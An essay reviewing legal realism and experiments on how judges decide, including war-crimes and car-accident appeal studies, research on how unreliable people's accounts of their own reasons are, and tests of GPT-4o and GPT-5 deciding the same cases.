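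The two views lead to different predictions about panels. If personality mostly determined how judges decide, judges hearing the same appeal would often disagree. Federal appeals panels are usually unanimous, which is evidence against Frank. The evidence is not very strong, since judges with similar training may have similar hunches and a judge who mildly disagrees may not bother to dissent.

Oliphant's method can also mislead. Anyone who sorts a few dozen cases by their facts can probably find some distinction that separates the winners from the losers, but it may fail on the next case. The remedy is to test whether the distinction predicts decisions that weren't used to find it.

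### When an opinion won't write

Richard Wasserstrom's distinction, introduced in the first section, addresses a different part of the critique. He could accept everything Hutcheson said about hunches and still deny that it counted against judicial opinions, because in his terms the hunch belongs to the process of discovery and the opinion to the process of justification. Oldfather notes that Wasserstrom did connect the two processes, holding that a method of discovery is worth adopting if it produces more conclusions that judges can justify than other methods do. By that standard, a record of producing such conclusions could be a reason for judges to rely on hunches.

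Martin Golding compared a judicial opinion to an experiment that tests a hypothesis. He thought it would be unfortunate if a judge's argument were a mere rationalization, but he did not think this would affect whether the argument justified the result.

But writing an opinion tests a judge's hunch only if she can fail to find an acceptable argument for the result she wants. Reports that some opinions "won't write" are therefore important. Drawing on her years as a judge and chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., Wald (1995) wrote in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* that it is "not so unusual" for a judge to change the rationale, or even the result, partway through for this reason. Hutcheson's account also leads us to expect that some hunches will fail, because the judge needs a category that at least seems to fit and won't always find one.

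Nobody knows how often judges abandon a result after drafting an opinion for it, because the draft normally isn't published. The public may learn of the change only from private papers, as it learned from Justice Blackmun's that Justice Kennedy had changed sides. Wald says judges would like to start writing with only "a tentative tilt" and see where the argument leads, but in virtually all cases the judge "picks her rhetoric to foreshadow the result."

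The author needs a second vote, so if several rationales would support the result, she uses the one that can win a majority, even if she prefers another. A colleague who dislikes the result may accept it if she drops a rationale he dislikes more. When the panel can't agree on an issue, she may dispose of it with a sentence saying that the remaining arguments need no discussion. The published reasons can therefore be a compromise that doesn't match what any of the judges thought.

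This matters because the rationale is part of what a court decides. Oldfather gives the example of a defendant who wins an accident case, either because he was careful or because the plaintiff was careless too. The reason makes no difference to that defendant, but a later defendant who carelessly injured a careless plaintiff will win only under the second rationale.

### Experiments on writing the reasons first

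In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) report four preregistered experiments on whether judges decide differently when they have to write down their reasons. The experiments concern what they call "hard cases", in which a formal legal rule favors one side and fairness favors the other. In the realists' difficult cases, by contrast, the rules themselves favor both sides. Earlier researchers had tested whether giving reasons protects judges from biases, while Katz and Zamir tested whether it makes people less willing to depart from a rule. They also tested whether a precedent that bent the rule in a hard case affects an easy one, whether a precedent that followed the rule in an easy case affects a hard one, and how giving reasons changes these effects.

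According to Katz's summary of the main result on Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making* page, judges who provide written justifications tend to decide more formalistically and rely less on their sense of what is fair. So writing justifications does seem to constrain judges somewhat, at least where the rule is clear enough to follow.

An earlier experiment gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, asked sitting Chinese judges to decide a case about a poor man who accidentally hit another man with his motorcycle while rushing his pregnant wife to the hospital after her water broke. The injured man spent 56 days in the hospital and lost a very large amount of income. The law required full compensation, which the driver could not easily afford. One group of judges decided the case and then gave reasons on the next page,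 while the other group wrote their reasons first.

Of the 44 judges who decided first, 14 (32%) ordered full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 (65%) who wrote first. The average award was 138,402 yuan in the first group and 183,490 yuan in the second. Both groups had to give reasons, so the difference came from the order in which they wrote and decided. The judges who decided first were also more confident, at 69% on average compared with 56%, and Liu suggests they had talked themselves into their conclusions. If the same thing happens in real courts, opinions written after the vote will sound more certain than the judges were when they voted.

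In a second set of experiments, 145 judges considered the case of a woman who chased three robbers in her car, hit their motorcycle and killed one of them. They had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defense or committed manslaughter. Some of them also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day. The bribe had no bearing on self-defense, and a separate court would deal with it. The table gives the average sentence in years.

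| Procedure | Not told of the bribe | Told of the bribe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons, then decide | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute, then decide | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

When judges wrote first, the effect of the bribe was about three-quarters smaller. But the groups were small, with only 51 judges in the whole first row, and the reduction was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally require.

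In the last row, judges who only had to wait a minute gave almost the same sentences as judges who wrote out their reasons, which counts against the idea that writing tests the argument. In another of Liu's experiments, judges made less impulsive decisions after answering a difficult question about a legal definition that was irrelevant to their case. Some of the benefit of writing may therefore come from slowing judges down or putting them in a legal frame of mind, rather than from showing them that an argument fails. Writing did close the gap in conviction rates, while waiting left it almost unchanged, at 14 percentage points compared with 15, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

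Hutcheson, following the legal scholar Max Radin, thought a judge's real struggle is to state reasons that will "pass muster". Liu told one group of judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously in class, and these judges decided no differently from the others. But this is weak evidence that concern for critics has no effect, because students who don't know the judge's name are a poor substitute for a higher court.

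American appeals courts mostly use the less disciplined order, deciding first and writing reasons afterward, and clerks usually do the writing. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), the published version of the bribery study, added an experiment in which judges delegated the writing of reasons, and found that delegation reinforced their biases. A real panel can still change its vote after seeing a draft, so it is somewhat better placed than a judge who decides first in an experiment. When the bias survives, readers are unlikely to notice it. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li 2019), which also studied Chinese judges, found that they may use a range of legal techniques to justify decisions influenced by improper factors.

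More discipline doesn't always mean better decisions. Oldfather reviews research on "verbal overshadowing", in which people who have to put their reasons into words make worse judgments. He thinks the danger is greatest where a decision depends on many facts and on impressions that are hard to articulate. Hutcheson's ship collision cases are of that kind, so he may have been right to wait for a hunch in them. In Katz and Zamir's hard cases, following the rule more strictly means giving less weight to fairness, which some people would not consider an improvement.

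Language models respond differently. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared people with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. Requiring reasons had little effect on these models, which have all since been superseded. When told to follow the law, the models already largely ignored fairness, so giving reasons could hardly have made them more formalistic. But when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the rules, so giving reasons could have made them much more formalistic.

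### What the opinions are worth to a learner

If Frank was right, a large collection of opinions contains little information about how courts decide. On his view, judges choose which facts to believe and add the rules after deciding, and any patterns in their decisions are specific to each judge. A model trained on the collection could learn the style in which judges justify decisions but not much else, unless its developers separated the opinions by judge.

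Llewellyn and Oliphant would be more optimistic, but would use the opinions mainly for their facts. A developer who agreed with them would delete the reasons and train on facts and outcomes. This would have worked well for promises not to compete, because nobody can describe such a dispute without saying whether the person had sold a business or left a job. It would work less well for a factor like sympathy, which a judge can easily leave out of an opinion.

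For Wasserstrom and Golding, opinions are worth learning from even if every one of them misreports how the judge decided. They contain examples of what lawyers accept as a justification, and a model that learned to recognize one could use that ability to check results reached in some other way. But almost all of its examples would be successes, because courts don't publish failed drafts. Justice Kennedy's first draft in the school prayer case would have been very useful to such a model, since it was a competent attempt that he himself judged a failure. Dissents help somewhat, because they attack arguments that a majority accepted, but they don't show where a judge gave up on an argument.

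On Hart's view, opinions are most trustworthy in cases at the core of a rule, where the stated reasons are probably the real ones. But judges write least about those cases, and more often choose to give long explanations in cases at the rule's uncertain edge. According to Wald, in the year to September 1994 federal appeals courts issued 7,019 published opinions and 20,114 unpublished ones, which often contain only a few sentences of reasoning.

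On Schauer's view, the order of the opinions matters. A rule given in the first opinion may determine the tenth decision, even if it had nothing to do with the first, because the judges in between felt bound by it. A developer could look for this effect by checking whether outcomes change after a court announces a new rule. A model trained on undated opinions in random order would have trouble learning the effect.

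Katz and Zamir's result complicates training on opinions of any kind. If judges follow the rules more closely when they have to write, the decisions with full opinions are not a representative sample of the court's decisions. Even a model that learned from them perfectly would predict too much formalism in the roughly three-quarters of appeals that the same judges decided in a few lines.

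## Federal judges decide a war crimes appeal

The realists knew judges from practice, but they never gave two judges the same case with one fact changed. Law professors Holger Spamann (Harvard) and Lars Klöhn (Berlin) tried this with US federal judges attending a seminar program at Harvard. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports that legally irrelevant facts about the defendant changed the rate at which judges upheld his conviction by 45 percentage points, while precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

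### The appeal

The study's *Online Appendix* (2026) reproduces the case file. Each judge was given a tablet with two short briefs, a statement of agreed facts and links to much longer documents, and 55 minutes to decide the case and explain the decision. The judges were instructed to imagine they were on the appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried people for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s.

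The defendant had been the top general of a country bordering Bosnia. He had supplied an armed group in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel, training and officers' pay, knowing that the group was shelling and sniping at civilians. The trial court sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting the group's crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not directed his help specifically at the crimes, and they disagreed only about whether the law required that. If it did, he had to go free. Spamann and Klöhn based the case on that of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general whom the real tribunal convicted in 2011 and acquitted on appeal in 2013.

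Some judges received a precedent called *Vasiljević*, which helped the defendant because it defined aiding and abetting as acts "specifically directed" at a crime. But the definition appeared in a single passage, while the tribunal was explaining a different kind of criminal liability. The others received *Šainović*, which hurt him because the tribunal discussed the question for more than twenty pages and concluded that the law did not require specific direction. Neither precedent was binding. Both involved different facts, and a lawyer could argue that the key passage in either was dicta, meaning remarks the court did not need to reach its result.

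Each judge's case also had one of two defendants. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who had become chairman of a nationalist party after he retired. The prosecution wrote in its brief that he had mocked the tribunal, and quoted him as regretting only that "too few of Serbia's enemies died." Ante Horvat was a Croat who had become vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, and his lawyers expressed his deep regret for the bloodshed in their brief. Remorse can be a reason for a shorter sentence, but it has no bearing on whether a man aided a crime years earlier.

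Spamann and Klöhn also asked law professors to predict the result, and the professors expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. The votes listed in the appendix showed the opposite. The table shows how many judges affirmed the conviction.

| | Precedent against him | Precedent for him | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 7 of 7 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 15 (86.7%) |
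| Horvat (sympathetic) | 4 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 17 (41.2%) |
| Total | 11 of 18 (61.1%) | 9 of 14 (64.3%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |

Judges affirmed slightly more often when they had the precedent that favored the defendant, which is the opposite of what a precedent should do.

Spamann and Klöhn's abstract on Harvard Law School's website puts the number of participating judges at 32, but their later work puts it at 31. The appendix lists 32 votes, including one counted as a reversal from a judge who wrote only that there had not been enough time to form a judgment. The later figure probably leaves this judge out. The 45-point gap is based on all 32 votes.

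The appendix also marks three votes as apparent mistakes, because the judges voted to reverse and then gave reasons for affirming. If we correct these votes and drop the judge who ran out of time, the rates become 14 of 15 for Vuković and 9 of 16 for Horvat. The gap shrinks to 37 percentage points but is still unlikely to be due to chance.

The size of the gap is very uncertain with so few judges. A rough 95% confidence interval for the original figure runs from 16 to 75 points. Significant results from experiments this small also tend to exaggerate the true effect. With about 16 judges for each defendant, a gap must reach roughly 34 points to be significant on the usual statistical test. If the true gap were 20 points, the result would probably not have been significant, and any significant result would have overstated the gap. The finding on precedent is just as imprecise, since the votes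 are compatible with an effect of up to about 30 points in the expected direction.

It is also unclear which difference between the defendants mattered, and "sympathy" is shorthand for all of them together. The defendants differed in nationality, remorse and career after the war, and Horvat's file mentioned that he had worked with NATO, which includes the United States. Only Vuković's file had an emotional closing paragraph from the prosecution, and only Horvat's had one from the defense.

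### What the judges wrote

According to the coding in the appendix, 20 of the 32 judges mentioned the precedent in their written reasons. Others relied on the wording of the statute, the policy problem of making every arms supplier a criminal, or how much the general knew. None of them gave the defendant's character as a reason. One judge mentioned Horvat's remorse but dismissed it, writing that Horvat had failed to condemn the crimes at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over."

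Of the judges who discussed the precedent, ten followed it and ten found a reason not to. Their choice seems to have depended on the defendant as well as on the precedent.

| Judges who followed the precedent, of those who mentioned it | Precedent against him | Precedent for him |
|---|---|---|
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 |

The legal materials were flexible enough for two judges to uphold Vuković's conviction by treating dicta in opposite ways. One had a precedent that favored Vuković and rejected its key statement as "dicta, not necessary to the decision." The other had a precedent against Vuković, conceded that the tribunal had made its statement "albeit in dicta", and proposed turning the dicta into law. Either position is defensible, especially since *Šainović* discussed the question at length and *Vasiljević* hardly did. It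 is harder to explain by law alone why every judge who discussed *Šainović* followed it against Vuković, while only half followed it against Horvat. But there were only 11 such judges in all, too few to prove anything.

A reader who saw only these explanations would think the judges had an ordinary disagreement about aiding and abetting, and a model trained on the explanations without the case files could not learn otherwise.

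### The same appeal in seven countries

Perhaps the precedents were simply too weak. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, tested this by giving the same appeal to judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India. They combined these judges with 29 of the Americans, for a total of 299. (They excluded the judge who gave no judgment and two others who might have seen two versions of the case because of frozen tablets.)

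Outside the United States, Spamann and colleagues added a third precedent, the real tribunal's decision to acquit Perišić, with the names and some details changed. Its facts matched the judges' case exactly, and its result depended on specific direction. They wrote that a judge who followed precedent at all would have had to reverse. Yet judges who received this precedent affirmed the conviction only six percentage points less often than those who received *Šainović*. The difference for *Vasiljević* was five points, and neither difference was statistically significant.

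The gap between the defendants was nine points, with a p-value of 0.06, just short of the usual standard for significance. This is much smaller than the American result, even though it includes the American judges. If their gap was about 40 points, they account for around four of the nine points, so the gap in the other six countries was probably about six points.

The gap may have been smaller because judges affirmed 81% of the convictions overall, which left less room for either factor to matter. Spamann and colleagues had wanted a close case and suspect that the gravity of the war crimes made judges reluctant to acquit. The first experiment may also have overstated the effect, as small experiments often do.

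The judges also had to choose a prison sentence. The instructions gave an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, picked at random, and judges who saw a higher number tended to give longer sentences. The correlation was weak (0.16) but statistically significant, and the effect of this legally irrelevant factor was again easier to detect than the effect of the precedent.

These results don't mean that judges ignore precedent in general. Spamann and colleagues point out that every American court has respected the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, including courts that had previously decided the other way. Everyone understood what the ruling required, and a lower court that defied it would have faced reversal. But courts often cite precedents when no earlier case is directly on point. The study also included the Chinese judges mentioned earlier, who responded to precedent but rarely cited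 it, so the effect of precedent was not equally weak everywhere.

The stakes were low, because no real defendant would go to prison and no higher court would review the decision. Judges might take the law more seriously if they had to defend their reading of it to colleagues. Still, the participants seem to have tried hard. Several objected to deciding such a grave case so quickly, and the researchers had to ask some judges repeatedly to finish writing. The format was also close to ordinary work, since a single judge decides many cases on paper, in about an hour each.

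The judges knew the case was difficult. The Americans guessed, on average, that 64% of their colleagues would decide as they had, but few of the judges' written reasons convey that much doubt.

### Law students and a car accident

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools who decided the same appeal. The students' decisions were strongly associated with the precedent but not with the defendant's character, while the reverse was true of the judges' decisions. The two groups also differed in how they read the documents and in the kinds of reasons they wrote.

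The precedents influenced the students, which weakens the objection that they were too feeble to influence anyone. GPT-4o also responded strongly to precedent when Posner and Saran gave it the case. One explanation is that students have learned to find the relevant authority and apply it, as exams require, while experienced judges have learned how easily they can distinguish a precedent that isn't binding. If so, experience may make judges feel less bound by weak precedents and leave more room for other influences. Comparing judges with students can't test this directly, because they also differ in age, career and much else.

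It also matters in practice to anyone who trains a model on reasons written by people other than judges. Law students are cheaper to hire as annotators, but they may decide cases more legalistically than a developer wants the model to.

Another experiment with federal judges tested the sympathy result more rigorously. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case, varying the law and which party was sympathetic. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose which comparisons to emphasize after seeing the results. They found no evidence that sympathy had any effect.

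The accident had links to both Kansas and Nebraska, and the judges had to decide which state's law applied. Some sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming, which uses the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in an imaginary court in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. According to the abstract of Klerman and Spamann (2024), judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two states at random.

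Some of the judges' departures from the law followed a pattern. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman 2023), a summary for specialists, reports some bias toward plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. It also reports that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to use the old place-of-accident rule.

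Both results may be correct, because an unpleasant driver is much less repellent than a general who wishes that more of his enemies had died, and judges see car accidents often enough to have settled habits for them. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviewed a wide range of experiments and field studies and concluded that judges rule more favorably for sympathetic litigants. But as Spamann and colleagues point out, most experiments in this literature gave judges a short summary and did not ask for reasons, so they were less like real judging than the car accident study.

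Overall, the evidence suggests that sympathy influences judges in some cases, probably by much less than 45 points. The finding that the law has a weak effect has held up better. It appeared in the original experiment, in most of the other countries and, to a lesser extent, in the car accident study. Bias isn't the only possible explanation for it, though. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review of the field, warns that legal or non-legal factors could account for the large share of decisions that experiments leave unexplained. Two judges may sincerely read the same precedent differently, and the precedent will then appear to have no consistent effect in the experiment.

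Part of what looks like a hidden procedure may just be disagreement among judges. A model could learn the judges' average tendency, but without knowing which judge was deciding, it could not predict how a decision would differ from that average.

### Parole hearings and the language of appeals courts

Field studies avoid the artificial setting but don't randomly assign the facts. The most famous one, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), shows why this is a problem. It examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole. Prisoners' chance of a favorable ruling was about 65% just after a food break and fell to almost zero before the next one. Many people concluded that hungry judges deny parole.

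Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the cases did not come up in random order. Prisoners without lawyers usually went last in a session, and they were less likely to succeed whatever the time of day. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that some of the decline would also appear if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break, since favorable rulings took longer. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* criticizes writers who use the study to argue for AI in the courts and concludes that the result is too doubtful to rely on. This seems right, because although fatigue may affect judges, we can't tell from the parole records by how much.

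*Motivated reasoning in the field* (Lu and Chen, 2025) uses a larger body of evidence, 318,474 opinions that US federal appeals courts published between 1891 and 2013. Lu and Chen replaced the names of people and places, then trained language models to guess from the start of an opinion whether its author was a Democrat or a Republican. Because the courts assign cases to panels more or less at random, judges of both parties should see similar cases. If party made no difference to their writing, the models would score about 0.5 on Lu and Chen's scale. The models always scored above that, and their average rose toward 0.8 after 1950.

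When Lu and Chen repeated the test with the opinions' citations to earlier cases, the scores were much closer to 0.5, though still above it. They suggest that judges have more freedom in how they describe a case than in which precedents they cite. The results also qualify the claim that published reasons omit what moved the judges, because a model can often infer a judge's party from the prose even though no judge gives party as a reason. A model trained to imitate such opinions could therefore pick up a partisan slant that none of the judges mentions.

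Lu and Chen call this motivated reasoning, the tendency to find arguments for what one already wants to believe, but their measure can't establish that. The start of an opinion often reveals who won, and judges from the two parties decide some kinds of cases differently, so the models may partly be detecting the results. A president of one party may also have appointed a judge because of her sincere legal philosophy. In either case, the writing would correlate with party even if the reasoning weren't distorted.

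Lu and Chen found that the party signal fell by 0.032 in the text and by 0.038 in the citations when a panel included judges from both parties, while judges became 0.6 percentage points more likely to dissent. They interpret this as judges moderating their language when a colleague from the other party will read it, but still voting as they prefer. Another explanation is that an author on a mixed panel has to write something that a colleague with different views can sign. Either way, the judges who face the most scrutiny from colleagues may publish reasons that reveal less about their votes.

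### When legal training protects judges

The best evidence against political bias comes from *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?*, in which Kahan, Evans and colleagues gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The judges disagreed along cultural lines about climate change and legalizing marijuana, just as the public did. But when judges and lawyers interpreted statutes, their answers did not depend on their cultural values. The public's answers did, and the law students were only modestly less biased than the public.

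Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect professional judgment, but only in decisions that involve legal reasoning. The term "situation sense" comes from Llewellyn. Their result supports his version of realism over Frank's, because if trained judges with opposite politics see the same legal answer, they share something more regular than personality.

This result can be consistent with the war crimes experiment, even though students there resisted an irrelevant factor better than judges did, because the two experiments looked for different things. Kahan and colleagues checked whether judges with different values gave different answers. An influence that all judges share, like the invented court's sympathy, would not show up in that comparison. Hardly anyone, liberal or conservative, likes a general who gloats about the dead, so judges could be free of political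 bias and still respond to Vuković's character.

The partisan differences Lu and Chen found in judges' writing are harder to reconcile with Kahan's result. Real appeals may include more politically charged cases and leave judges more room for choice than a set of short problems does. Or party may affect how judges write more than how they decide. If so, their language would make their decisions look more partisan than they are, and a model that learned to associate that language with particular outcomes could end up more partisan than the judges.

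### Whether the judges knew

The judges in the war crimes experiment may not have known that Vuković's character influenced them, or they may have known and left it out of their reasons because the law didn't allow them to consider it. Some judges do knowingly use methods that their opinions don't describe. In a 2017 interview that Lu and Chen quote, Richard Posner said that he first asked what a sensible resolution would be and only then checked whether a precedent or "some other legal obstacle" stood in the way. But that was a deliberate method, and a judge may find an influence such as sympathy much harder to notice.

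*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic argument that people often can't notice such influences. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The shares who chose each pair, from left to right, were 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. None of the shoppers mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the experimenters suggested it.

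Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only read a description of an experiment often gave the same explanations as people who had taken part. They concluded that people often explain their own behavior using common beliefs about its causes, which an outsider can apply just as well. Judges may do the same when they explain a vote. Lawyers generally believe that precedent matters to judges, so a judge who looks for the cause of her decision is likely to identify a precedent.

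Newell and Shanks (2014) criticize the stocking experiment in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*. They suggest that the shoppers may have examined the stockings in order and preferred the most recent pair when they noticed no difference. Position would then have affected the choice only indirectly, and a shopper who said she had chosen by quality would have been describing her comparison correctly. A judge could similarly say that she thought only about specific direction and found the argument against it more convincing in Vuković's case. Her account would be sincere and accurate but incomplete, because changing the defendant would still have changed her vote.

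Other experiments show that people can easily justify a choice they never made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, and by the most generous count they detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Their explanations for the wrong face were about as detailed and confident as their explanations for real choices, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only the wrong face had.

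Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had people fill in a survey of their moral opinions, then secretly reversed two of the statements they had rated. When they discussed their answers afterward, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said they believed.

These experiments show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how someone made a choice, but not that most explanations are wrong. Choosing between two strangers' faces takes seconds and rarely involves explicit reasons, while the American judges spent an average of 36 minutes on the appeal. A judge who has worked through a statute step by step probably remembers some of those steps correctly.

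The judges in the war crimes experiment had little to gain by hiding their reasons, since they wrote anonymously and nobody could reverse their decisions or criticize them by name. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, but habit may have been enough to keep improper reasons out, because judges spend their careers writing opinions that include only legally relevant reasons. Each judge also saw only one of the defendants, so none could directly observe how the defendant affected the decision. A judge might know that Vuković disgusted her without knowing whether she would have released Horvat.

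A developer's options depend on whether judges know their real reasons. If judges know them but leave them out of published opinions, private memos, drafts and interviews should show more of how they decided, and a model could learn from those. If judges don't know, even their most candid writing will omit the real reasons. Asking them to annotate their old decisions with the true reasons would then produce more text about precedent, and a developer would have to estimate the influence of sympathy from case files and votes.

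## GPT-4o and GPT-5 decide the cases given to the judges

Posner and Saran gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 with no special legal training. The precedent affected its decisions but the defendant's character did not, which is roughly the opposite of what Spamann and Klöhn had found with federal judges. Posner and Saran then gave the car accident case to a newer model, GPT-5, and in 200 runs it always chose the law that the experiment's designers considered correct. Eric Posner attributes these results to the models having learned law from the reasons judges publish, so that they decide cases the way judges only say they do. The results are also consistent with several other explanations.

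### The war crimes appeal, a hundred times

GPT-4o received the agreed facts, both briefs and the statute word for word. The trial judgment was too long, at about 229,000 tokens when the model could take in only 128,000. Posner and Saran therefore had GPT-4o summarize the judgment and the precedent, and gave it the summaries. They told it that it was an appeals judge at the tribunal and asked for a decision with a one-paragraph explanation. Each of the four versions of the case got 25 runs. The table shows how often GPT-4o upheld the conviction, with the law students and judges for comparison. (The judges' figures correct the three apparent voting mistakes and leave out the judge who ran out of time.)

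| Precedent | Defendant | GPT-4o | Law students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against him | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Against him | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| For him | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |
| For him | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |

GPT-4o affirmed in 98% of runs when the precedent was against the defendant and 76% when it favored him. This 22-point gap is statistically significant, though smaller than the students' gap of about 32 points. Sympathy made no significant difference. GPT-4o affirmed slightly more often for the sympathetic defendant (90%) than for the unsympathetic one (84%), the opposite of the effect sympathy would be expected to have.

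All hundred decisions came from one model, so the significance tests show only that its tendencies on this one case are fairly stable. Its individual decisions were less stable. When Posner and Saran later repeated the runs with the same random seeds, which should have reproduced the same answers, 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

GPT-4o still upheld three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favored reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias toward affirming, because appeals courts affirm most of the decisions they review. No judge gives that high affirmance rate as a reason for a ruling, so the model would have had to learn the bias from outcomes, or from someone's remark that most appeals fail. But the precedent for reversal was weak, so a careful lawyer might not have followed it either.

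GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges. It never discussed policy, which 16% of the judges and 63% of the students did. Neither GPT-4o nor the judges mentioned sympathy, but GPT-4o's omission accurately reflected how it decided, as far as this experiment shows. The results were much the same when Posner and Saran asked for a decision without an explanation, so the request for reasons did not cause the formalism.

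### Six attempts to make it decide like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by changing its instructions. They first asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would affirm. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, so its forecast hardly depended on the version.

Next, the researchers told GPT-4o to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because real judges often do. GPT-4o mentioned the defendant's good works but dismissed them as irrelevant to his guilt. Sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions, but the effect of precedent disappeared, even though 89% of the explanations still cited precedent. With this prompt, GPT-4o's stated reasons no longer matched what the experiment could detect in its decisions.

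For the third attempt, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. Posner and Saran then told it to decide the appeal itself using each judge's philosophy, and it affirmed every time. When deciding as a legal realist, it wrote about the need to punish people who enable war crimes from a distance.

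Posner and Saran take this as a sign that formalism is deeply ingrained in GPT-4o. The test can't show that, because they ran it only on the version of the case where the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent was against him. An actual legal realist might also convict a general who knowingly supplied an army that was shelling civilians, and would probably give reasons much like GPT-4o's.

For the fifth prompt, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that it was a legal scholar judging whether the trial court had been right. Precedent mattered even more than before, and sympathy had a significant effect for the first time, though GPT-4o's explanations again didn't mention it. They say this brought GPT-4o closer to the judges. But by their own description, it agreed more often with the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, the reverse of what the judges did. Unless they have described the direction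 wrongly, the result is as likely to be noise as a sign of realism. A final prompt, which asked GPT-4o to imagine itself as a subject in a social science experiment, changed nothing. In the abstract of their 2025 working paper, Posner and Saran conclude that "Judge AI is a formalist judge, not a human judge", and say the whole effort had "no success".

They did not try fine-tuning, partly because the judges' explanations never mention sympathy, so training on published opinions would be unlikely to teach a model to consider it. They write that if such a model did decide more like the judges, it would more plausibly have learned a statistical association between the type of case and the outcome. But that association is what a model needs to reproduce the judges' actual procedure, whether or not using it counts as considering sympathy.

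Posner and Saran also reran the appeal on six other models, each at two settings for randomness, and the results varied more. All but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decided more like the students than the judges. Meta's Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic defendant at both settings. GPT-4.1 did so at one setting, and at the other it affirmed more often when the precedent favored reversal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the unsympathetic defendant at one setting and neither defendant at the other.

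Posner and Saran suggest that these models showed sympathy effects because they could read the documents in full, while GPT-4o's summaries had probably left out the subtle cues. But by their own account, the cues were only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o had read word for word.

### GPT-5 and the car accident

Some readers objected to the war crimes appeal, an odd case for an American judge. *Silicon Formalism*, by the same two authors, replaces it with the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to federal judges. The passenger's damages for pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. Wyoming's rule called for the law of the state where the accident happened, and the designers thought South Dakota's looser standard called for the law of the state where both people lived.

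GPT-5 read the complete materials and decided each of the eight versions 25 times. It chose the designers' answer in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the judges. Changing which party was more sympathetic made no difference to GPT-5's decisions and no significant difference to the judges'. GPT-5's score also stayed the same when it was told that it was part of an experiment and which facts the experimenters had chosen deliberately.

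The 52% figure somewhat understates the judges' performance, because 48 of the 61 judges sat in the imaginary South Dakota court, where the law was harder to apply, while GPT-5's runs were split evenly between the two courts. Weighting the courts equally would raise the judges' score to about 61%.

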